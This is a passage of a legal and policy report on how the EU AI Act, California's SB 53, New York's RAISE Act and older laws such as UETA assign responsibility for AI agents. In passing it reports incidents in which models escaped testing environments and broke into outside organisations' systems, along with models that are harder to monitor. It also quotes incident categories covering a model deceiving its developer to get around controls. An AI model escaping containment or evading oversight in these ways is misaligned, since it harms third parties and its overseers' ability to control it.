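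The Commission's reading serves the Act's purpose better, because the incidents show that a model can cause harm before release. A court that reasoned like Mr Justice Stephen in the telephone case might accept it, for example by deciding that a test with access to outside systems is more than research. But Stephen was applying a broad definition, whereas here a court would have to get around an explicit exclusion. Christoph Winter, who edited a legal commentary on these rules, told the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most important ones can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way.

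The available remedies are also poorly suited to a model in testing. The AI Office can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, but these powers have little effect if nobody is selling the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had shut the model down and was using another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they can demand, possibly including limits on internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. Such limits would be more useful than a recall. Legislators could also base the duties on training or internal use, as some American states have begun to do.

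### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission interprets "model" broadly, a provider could argue that a new version of an old model also has until 2027.

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order providers to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The unit responsible had 36 people just before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

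The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Soares reports that the requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published summaries of their training data.

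On 11 September, in response to a question about the incidents, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That month the Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required about a testing incident in May.

In October it emerged that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer. It had first looked at documents the companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.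 The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

No fine, restriction or recall seems to have followed by early December 2026. This fits the AI Office's stated approach, which CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes as holding technical discussions first and using formal powers when those fall short. Four months is also a short time for an investigation. But the Commission's questioning of the two companies does not settle whether it could punish a provider for what an unreleased model did.

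Several policy organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they call for evaluations, fines and removal from the market where the answers justify them. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as their estimates of training compute, which the signatories want the EU to be able to check.

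## Provider and deployer: who answers for an agent

The AI Act divides responsibility among the provider of the model, the provider of the AI system and the deployer who uses the system. Its rules for general-purpose models fall on the company that trained the model, which did not choose the office agent's tools or ask the agent to rank job applicants. This division works well if each company knows enough about its own part to carry out its duties, but much of an agent's risk comes from how the parts combine.

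### Three roles

A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25* applies whether or not customers pay, and it also covers a company that puts its own system into service. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity.

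| Role | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The firm that trained the model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training content; manage systemic risk if the model is in that class |
| System provider | The twelve-person seller | Design the agent to disclose that it is an AI; if it is high-risk, also manage risks, allow human oversight, complete a conformity assessment and monitor the system after sale |
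| Deployer | The customer | Support staff in learning about AI; if the agent is high-risk, also follow the instructions, assign a competent overseer, keep logs and inform the applicants |

A conformity assessment is a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, done before the system goes on sale. Sellers of recruitment systems can do the check themselves.

The supplier and the 200 job applicants have no role. They can complain to an authority, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act gives individuals no right to sue. An applicant who wanted compensation would have to rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination law.

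A company that takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database is both provider and deployer under the Act, because it has developed an AI system and put it into service. Osmond and Jego argue that the line between the two roles "collapses" in this case, but the company is still responsible under the Act. The example is better evidence of a different problem, which is that the company may know little about the model it downloaded.

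If the customer takes the office agent home and asks it to choose a childminder from 20 applicants, the customer is probably not a deployer, because the use is private. A nursery that used the agent for the same task would be. The seller keeps its own duties in both cases. It would be unreasonable to expect a household to keep logs and train an overseer, but without a deployer, the childminders lose the person who would have had to tell them about the AI.

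### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 deals with companies that change a system after it has gone on the market. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the current text, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
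- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The first case mostly concerns resale. A payroll company that sold someone else's recruitment agent under its own brand would become the provider, although the two companies could divide the work differently by contract.

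The other two cases depend on whether the system was already high-risk. If the seller markets the office agent only for purchasing, a customer who connects it to accounting software is still a deployer, because the agent was not high-risk before and its purpose has not become high-risk. The customer does not become the model's provider either, since connecting a tool uses no training compute.

A customer who repurposes an agent to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even without changing any software. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a similar example. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, then returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider because it changed the system's purpose.

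Schnurr finds it less clear whether a company becomes a provider when it gives all its staff a general assistant and the HR department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, but still ranks the candidates by hand. If it did, a great many employers would become providers, which he thinks would undermine the Act's attempt to match duties to risk. His concern is reasonable, although his paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in who counts as a provider. One solution would be to ask whether the employer has adopted the assistant for hiring, for example by writing a standard prompt to use for every vacancy, but an employer could then avoid the duties by keeping the practice informal.

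An agent's purpose can also change without anyone choosing the new one. Suppose the customer asks the office agent to clear an inbox and decline anything that does not deserve a meeting. The inbox contains 200 job applications, and the agent rejects 190 of them. Neither the seller nor the customer chose recruitment as a purpose. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. A regulator could hold the customer responsible for giving such a broad instruction, or the seller for allowing it, but Article 25 has no rule for deciding between them.

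### What counts as a substantial modification

For a system that is already high-risk, the Act defines a substantial modification in three steps:

1. Someone changes the system after it has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its original conformity assessment.
3. The change affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

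Schnurr applies this to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor had not anticipated these changes, they would probably amount to a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider.

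He also describes smaller changes without settling them. The definition suggests these answers:

| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises | Probably | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level retail jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Probably not, if the vendor planned for this | The original assessment covers it |
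| The retailer changes the scoring weights in the vendor's settings | Probably not, if the vendor tested those settings | The original assessment covers it |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Depends on the original assessment | The vendor remains the provider either way |

The vendor's original assessment matters in every row. Schnurr notes that this gives vendors a strategic choice. Assessing a wide range of uses takes more work at the start, but assessing a narrow range leaves more customers at risk of becoming providers.

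For agents, much of this choice concerns tools. Nannini and colleagues think that an agent can select tools from a documented catalogue without being substantially modified, as long as the provider foresaw, tested and assessed that behaviour. If the seller of a recruitment agent tests it with 40 tools, a customer who connects one of them is still a deployer, but may become the provider by connecting a tool outside that set, such as a service that scores applicants' social media posts.

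They consider it harder to classify an agent that starts using its existing tools in new ways. This may meet the second and third steps, but it is doubtful whether anyone has made a change. If nobody has, Article 25 does not transfer responsibility to the customer, so the seller remains responsible for behaviour it may not be able to see.

### What the original provider must supply

Once a customer becomes the provider, the original seller stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". The provider's duties then fall on the company that decided to use the agent for hiring, but that company may not have access to the seller's code or test results. The Act therefore requires the seller to cooperate.

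The original version of Article 25 described this duty in general terms. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that also delayed the high-risk rules, added details. Where relevant, the seller must now:

- supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess its compliance
- explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails
- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

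Sellers that refuse to cooperate can also face fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, puts breaches of the cooperation duties in the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower figure for small ones. If the twelve-person seller had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €60,000.

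There is an important exception. A seller does not have to cooperate or hand over documents if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Combined with the Commission's draft guidelines on intended purpose, this gives three possible results when a customer uses the office agent to rank applicants:

| How the seller markets the agent | Provider of the high-risk system | Must the seller help the customer? |
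|---|---|---|
| For any office task, without excluding hiring | The seller | The seller has the provider's duties itself |
| For purchasing, without mentioning hiring | The customer | Yes |
| For purchasing, with high-risk uses clearly ruled out | The customer | No |

When a customer changes the purpose, the duty to help therefore applies only in the middle row. A careful seller can move to the bottom row by adding a clear statement to its materials. The duty matters more when a customer rebrands or modifies a system that was already high-risk, because the seller can't claim to have ruled out high-risk use.

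The exception is fair to small sellers, who should not have to share their documents because a customer ignored their instructions. It could also protect job applicants, because a customer who cannot get the documents will struggle to complete a conformity assessment and so should not use the agent for hiring. But this protection works only if customers realise that they have become providers, and an office manager who asks an agent to rank some CVs may not realise this.

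### Tool makers, websites and other companies' agents

The office agent also depends on companies that have none of the three roles. It reads a job board, sends messages through an email service and pays through a payment company. Gardhouse and colleagues call this perhaps the thorniest part of the problem, because tools are central to what an agent can do, but their makers are usually neither model providers nor system providers.

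The Act deals with suppliers mainly through contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for that system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies covered. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that the change would extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models.

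This rule applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover the agent when it buys printer paper. It exempts publicly available open-source tools. It also depends on the system's provider knowing who supplies the tools, and the provider may not know if the customer connected them. It does not fit an ordinary website either, because the owner may not know that an agent is reading the page.

The new fines also have a gap, because they apply to "providers and operators" and the Act's definition of an operator does not include a company that only supplies tools. If a tool maker refused to sign an agreement, the authorities could apparently fine the agent's seller but not the tool maker.

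Tool makers often control the best safeguards. Nannini and colleagues argue that telling an agent not to delete files is not a security control, and that the agent should have no means of deleting them. An agent that only summarises email should be able to read messages but not send or delete them. This is easy if the email service offers read-only access. Otherwise, the seller has to build its own barrier between the agent and the service.

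When the office agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, each agent has its own provider and deployer, but no one is responsible for the negotiation as a whole. The rule on written agreements probably does not apply, because the supplier's agent is not a component of the office agent.

Different authorities may also supervise the two agents. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If the supplier's agent is one of these, the AI Office supervises it. A national authority supervises the office agent, because its seller uses another firm's model. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a case, and the office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

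### The many-hands argument

Gardhouse and colleagues describe this as a "many-hands problem", an idea that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. When many people contribute to a harmful result, each may have too little knowledge or control to be clearly responsible for it. With an agent, the model's developer knows how the model behaves in tests, the seller knows how it built the harness, and the customer knows what the job requires. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties to disclose information do not give any of them all of this knowledge, or the means to stop the agent.

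Some of these problems are fairly easy to solve by sharing information. Suppose four companies supply parts of a recruitment agent, and each part handles 98 percent of applications correctly. If the errors are independent, the share that all four handle correctly is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92

About 16 of the 200 applicants would be affected by at least one error, even though every company could truthfully report 98 percent accuracy. Anyone with all four figures could work this out, so a duty to disclose them would help.

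Disclosure helps less when a change in one part affects how another behaves. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses AI systems from four vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third's output to help allocate beds.

The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. On its own, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But a given risk score now means something different, so the second and third systems may be working with inputs outside the range their vendors tested. The alarms could become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

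The first vendor could announce its update without knowing how it would affect the alarms. The alarm vendor could find out only by testing the two systems together, which requires access to both. This supports Gardhouse and colleagues' claim that companies further down the chain need both information and the technical means to monitor or override an agent. However, the hospital case is invented, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

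### Can contracts and standards close the gap?

The best reply is that the Act already provides for much of this. The amended cooperation duty includes access for testing, which the alarm vendor needs, and the rule on written agreements can require the same from suppliers. That rule also helps small companies bargain with large ones. The twelve-person seller could not normally demand test access from the firm that trained its model, but it can if the agent is high-risk and the law requires both companies to agree on what the seller needs. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which would reduce small companies' legal costs.

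Contracts can also assign responsibility to the wrong party. Gardhouse and colleagues report that software companies in the United States left users to manage risks they had little control over. The model terms will be voluntary, and Article 25 protects trade secrets, so a supplier can still argue about how much it must reveal.

Technical standards could reduce those arguments by specifying what suppliers must test and disclose, but most of the standards are late. Schnurr reports that the AI Office is also preparing guidelines on substantial modification and responsibilities between companies.

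EU rules are more specific about responsibility within a single company than across companies. Under the Code of Practice, providers of the most capable models should assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has a detailed checklist for this. There is no similar guidance on which of the separate companies behind an agent should monitor how its parts work together.

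Article 25, like the other high-risk duties, does not apply yet, so there is no enforcement record to settle the question. The best available evidence concerns what developers disclose voluntarily. The AI Agent Index records published information about agents' technical and safety features. According to Nannini and colleagues, it found that fewer than 20 percent of developers disclose a formal safety policy and fewer than 10 percent report an external safety evaluation.

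These figures suggest that voluntary publication is not enough for people without a contract. A job applicant, a website owner or a company whose agent negotiates with someone else's can usually see only what the developer has made public. The figures do not show that contracts will fail, since developers may give business customers information that they do not publish.

Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already report under the Act, for example in the AI Office. This could reveal patterns that no single company would notice, such as several recruitment agents failing after the same job board changed its pages. Pooling would work better if tool makers also had to report, which would probably require another amendment. The last amendment took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, so legislators can change these roles quite quickly if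 they agree on what to change.

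## Laws that name the developer or the agent

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for an agent among several companies according to what each supplies or does. California and New York instead place duties on the few companies that train the largest models. Other governments and some researchers have tried to describe the agent itself.

### Two triggers, one inside the other

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had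 more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations | No duties | No duties |
| A model above 10^26 operations | Basic duties | All duties |

New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, now uses the same two triggers and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original also used compute to determine which developers counted as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure. The amendment also cut the maximum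 penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report serious incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. California also bars developers from punishing safety staff for reporting dangers.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The state can penalise the company for breaking its own framework.

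AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Its weakness is that a vague framework is easier to follow than a demanding one. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring independent audits of developers' safety practices (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). California has since passed two AI auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as a state-recognised auditing framework.

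The California and New York Acts differ mainly in how closely the state supervises the companies.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts |
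| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In both states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must report an incident, but neither Act sets a fine for failing to do so.

### Which incidents count

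Both Acts address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as theft or murder.

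A developer has to report four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

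Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt, which is an odd gap. California's protections for whistleblowers use a wider definition, which includes damage to property.

These definitions also fit the events of 2026 poorly. Several developers' models reached other organisations' computer systems during tests. If nobody was injured and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, only the fourth category could apply. But that category concerns deceiving the developer, and a model can break into another organisation's systems without deceiving its developer.

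California's government seems to agree that the list is too short. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It recommended wider incident reporting, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and minimum standards set by the state instead of by the companies. These are proposals, and the Act has not changed.

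### Models that stay inside the company

The state Acts are clearer than the EU's Act about unreleased models. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power, even if it never sells the model. A large developer's framework must cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

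A developer that lets an outside group test a model has not "deployed" the model under either Act, so the developer does not yet have to publish the report that accompanies a release. This seems sensible, since a developer might otherwise avoid outside testing to delay publication.

The summaries are confidential, and neither Act lets the state stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. The Acts are mainly useful as a source of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California could carry out its Act, says the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices but gives public bodies the means to check what the companies say.

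### Has the trigger moved to the developer?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that, under the California and New York laws, whether stricter duties apply depends less on the technical artefact and more on characteristics of the developer. In their view, this avoids some of the AI Act's difficulties in classifying risk.

The claim is about half right, because the model still determines whether the law applies, and revenue then determines how much of it applies. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under either Act, because it has no frontier model. If a frontier developer's revenue rises from $400 million to $600 million, it has to publish a framework the following year even if its models haven't changed. New York's amendment is the best evidence for the claim, since it replaced a criterion based on computing with one based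 on the company.

The larger change is that a developer's framework applies to all its frontier models, whatever customers do with them, so nobody has to decide whether a model's intended purpose is recruitment or buying paper. This avoids the hardest question in the EU's rules for AI systems. It also means that the duties stay the same when an agent gains access to a bank account, even though that access makes it more dangerous.

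Revenue has some advantages as a trigger. Accountants already measure it, and a company is unlikely to give up sales just to avoid publishing a safety framework. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the requirements by training its models through a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that raised several billion dollars from investors, trained a frontier model and sold almost nothing would not count as a large frontier developer.

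Gardhouse and colleagues raise a related concern that laws aimed at large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. California's legislature anticipated this, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

Updating the triggers will be slow. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the Act will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. But the department can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation,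 but the triggers are in the statute.

### The office agent's maker and its supplier

If the office agent runs on the model from the earlier example, trained with just over 10^25 operations, neither Act applies to anyone involved. If the twelve-person company switches to a model that a supplier with $5 billion in revenue trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that supplier is a large frontier developer and has all the duties.

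The small company then fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations. Both Acts count fine-tuning together with the original training, so the modified model comes to 2.0001 × 10^26 operations and is still a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the small company has used only one ten-thousandth of that. On the most natural reading, it is not a frontier developer and has no duties, whatever its revenue.

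The supplier's duties have little to do with what the office agent does in its first three weeks. An unfair ranking of 200 job applicants is not a catastrophic risk. Theft could be, but only on a huge scale. If 200,000 office agents each obtained $6,000 through false refund claims that no person reviewed, the total would be:

200,000 × $6,000 = $1.2 billion

That is above the $1 billion limit, but lawyers could still argue about whether 200,000 separate frauds with one cause are a "single incident". The Acts also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The supplier could blame the harness, for example by showing that the harness had given the model false information that deliveries had not arrived. This exclusion could matter a great deal for agents, because the harm they cause often comes from the combination of the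 model and other software.

The small company could also take its agent outside both Acts by changing supplier. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the platforms people use to automate computer work sometimes connect to frontier models and sometimes to other models. If the new supplier's model were smaller, the office agent could keep the same payment card, mailbox and customers, but no company behind it would have duties under either Act.

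### Federal law has not displaced them

By early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden either Act, and two drafts that would have affected them had not become law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the first, a June proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

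By its own terms, California's Act does not apply where federal law preempts it. In both states, a state office can also designate a federal incident-reporting system that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow that system instead. A developer that makes this choice and breaks the federal rules would still violate the state Act.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but it also finds growing agreement that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. Those duties therefore look more durable than the state laws that impose them, because Congress could replace the laws and keep much of their content.

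### Wheeler's case for regulating behaviour

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it reclassified broadband in 2015, would move further away from defining the technology. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he argues that lawmakers should regulate how powerful companies behave, as Congress did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 after digital networks had allowed telephone, cable and broadcasting companies to enter each other's markets. On his account, Congress told the FCC to find the chokepoints through which established companies could keep rivals out, and did not try to predict where the technology would go. The FCC responded with more than 100 rulemakings and other actions.

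In telecommunications the main chokepoint was the "last mile", the physical connection to the customer. Wheeler describes AI as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He expects profits from models to shrink as cheaper and open models improve. He thinks the companies that own models will therefore move into applications, and may use their control of the lower layers to shut out competitors. The office agent's maker is one such competitor. Its model supplier could start selling its own office agent, then raise the price of the model or withhold the newest version.

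Wheeler proposes two steps, both under an independent expert agency. The first would require fair and non-discriminatory access to essential inputs such as computing power and models, subject to national security and safety. The second would deal with effects through safety evaluations, audits, consumer protection and civil rights law. He considers this order essential because he thinks nobody can audit a system they cannot see, test or access.

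The main objection is that the first step addresses market power more than safety. It would help the maker of the office agent buy a model on fair terms, but companies in a competitive market can still sell agents that rank applicants unfairly or delete files. Wider access might also increase misuse, which is presumably why Wheeler makes an exception for safety.

The order he insists on also seems unnecessary. California makes developers disclose risks without requiring them to sell anything to competitors, so a regulator can get information before the market is open. His point is stronger for independent researchers and small companies, who have no legal power to demand that information.

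The history gives Wheeler's argument mixed support. He concedes that "scale won" and that telecommunications markets became concentrated again despite the 1996 Act. The Act also did more than address chokepoints, and its definition of a telecommunications service led to the long dispute over broadband. A rule about behaviour would need definitions too, because someone must decide which inputs are essential and which companies control them. But an agency can answer those questions with evidence about prices and alternatives, which is easier than deciding what a word like "offering" meant in 1996.

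### Defining the agent

Neither state Act defines an AI agent, and neither does the EU's AI Act. California and New York come closest in the clause about conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This describes an agent acting alone, but the clause applies only when a catastrophe is possible. More direct definitions come mostly from voluntary guidance and from researchers.

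Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, covering systems that plan over several steps and act to achieve a user's goal. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, keep people accountable by requiring approval at important points, test and monitor the agent, and make sure users understand their own responsibilities. A company following this advice might let the office agent buy paper up to a spending limit but require approval before it rejects an applicant. The advice suits agents well because it concerns permissions, but following it is voluntary.

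The United States is working on technical standards. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, asked for comments on how to secure AI agents, which it described as systems that can plan and take autonomous actions affecting the real world. In February it started an initiative on agent standards, including ways for agents to work together securely. These standards are also voluntary.

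Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent as a system able to "take actions to pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight". As with the other two descriptions, it is clear whether the simplest and the most capable software fits, but unclear whether software in between does.

| Software | Pursues complex goals with limited oversight | Plans and acts on the real world | Plans several steps towards a user's goal |
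|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, its goal is simple | No, it does not plan | No, it does not plan |
| Trading program | Depends on the program | Depends on whether it plans | Depends on whether it plans |
| Chatbot with search | Doubtful, since a person reads the answer | Doubtful, since it mostly gathers information | Probably |
| Office agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A definition of an AI agent needs to require more than independent action. Without the words "complex goals", the phrase "limited human oversight" would cover a thermostat, because it turns the heating on without anyone's approval.

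A trading program is harder to classify. One that sells a share whenever its price falls below $50 is much like a thermostat. Another might split a large order into hundreds of small ones and adjust their timing as prices move, which looks like planning even if an engineer wrote every rule. Either program could lose more money in a minute than the office agent spends in a year, so the complexity of a program's goal is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

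The chatbot could change category if its provider connects it to the user's email. It could then send messages as well as find information, which would make it much like the office agent. If a customer insists on approving every step, the office agent has a lot of human oversight, so the same product might be an agent for one customer and not for another.

### When to fix a definition

A good definition would let lawmakers write duties that suit agents better than the existing ones do. They could require spending limits, a record of each action, and approval before any irreversible step. Such duties make little sense for a model that only writes text, and the state Acts contain nothing like them for ordinary uses.

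But a definition written now might fit only the agents of 2026. Ziosi and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave people exposed to serious risks. Judging by the telephone cases, the choice of institution matters as much as the timing. The FCC could replace its own failed distinction between communications and data processing, but not the version Congress later wrote into a statute. A mistaken definition of an agent would therefore do less damage in a voluntary standard or an agency rule than in a statute.

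Lawmakers can also regulate the task and leave the agent undefined. WilmerHale reports that in September 2026 California enacted SB 947, which limits employers who rely solely on automated decision systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The limits would apply whether the system was an agent, a chatbot or a spreadsheet formula. Business groups objected that the bill's definitions were too broad. This approach also covers only the tasks that lawmakers have thought of. For example, an employer could break SB 947 by asking an agent which staff to dismiss, but might not by asking it to rank job applicants.

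The safest statutory definition is probably narrow and written for a single duty, like the FCC's definition of internet telephony for emergency calls. If lawmakers wanted a record of every purchase that software makes, they could cover any software that can spend money without a person approving each payment. That would include an office agent that makes purchases and most trading programs, but not a thermostat or a chatbot. It would also include a bank's monthly standing order, so even this definition would need an exception from the start.

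## Electronic agents and authorised access: older general laws

In 1999, American drafters defined software agents as "electronic agents" in a model statute so that nobody could escape a contract merely because a computer had made it. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986. Neither law depends on the size of an agent's model, its intended purpose or its developer's revenue. Both can apply to AI agents without amendment, but courts still have to decide whose act it is when an agent does something.

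### The electronic agent of 1999

Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. UETA removes obstacles to electronic business, such as rules that demand paper, and leaves most of contract law unchanged. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

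UETA defines an electronic agent as "a computer program or an electronic or other automated means used independently" to start an action or respond to electronic records, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". The drafters' examples are an online bookshop's ordering system and a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier. The office agent also easily fits this definition.

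Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or saw the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The drafters explain that the intention a contract needs "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

Under this rule, if the office agent clicks "I agree" on a supplier's site, the customer has probably accepted conditions of use that none of its staff have read. Those conditions could include a ban on AI agents.

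Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid just because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. Other law determines when an action is attributable. Whitaker (2001), in *ESIGN & the UETA*, notes that the Act adopts UETA's definition of an electronic agent with no material change. E-SIGN has no rule of its own for correcting errors.

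### A tool, unlike a human agent

In agency law, an agent is a person, such as an employee or a broker, who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. Agents owe loyalty to the people they act for, called principals, and may have to compensate outsiders if they claim authority they do not have. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of the common law that courts often follow, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. It treats the program as an instrument of whoever uses it. UETA's official comments likewise call an electronic agent a "tool".

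The difference between an employee and a program matters when an order is wrong. If an employee told to buy 10 boxes of paper buys 1,000, the employer can argue that the employee had no authority to do so. The argument fails if the employer had led the supplier to believe the employee had that authority, but the employer may then have a claim against the employee. A program has no legal authority of its own and no money to pay a claim, so its order counts as the user's own act.

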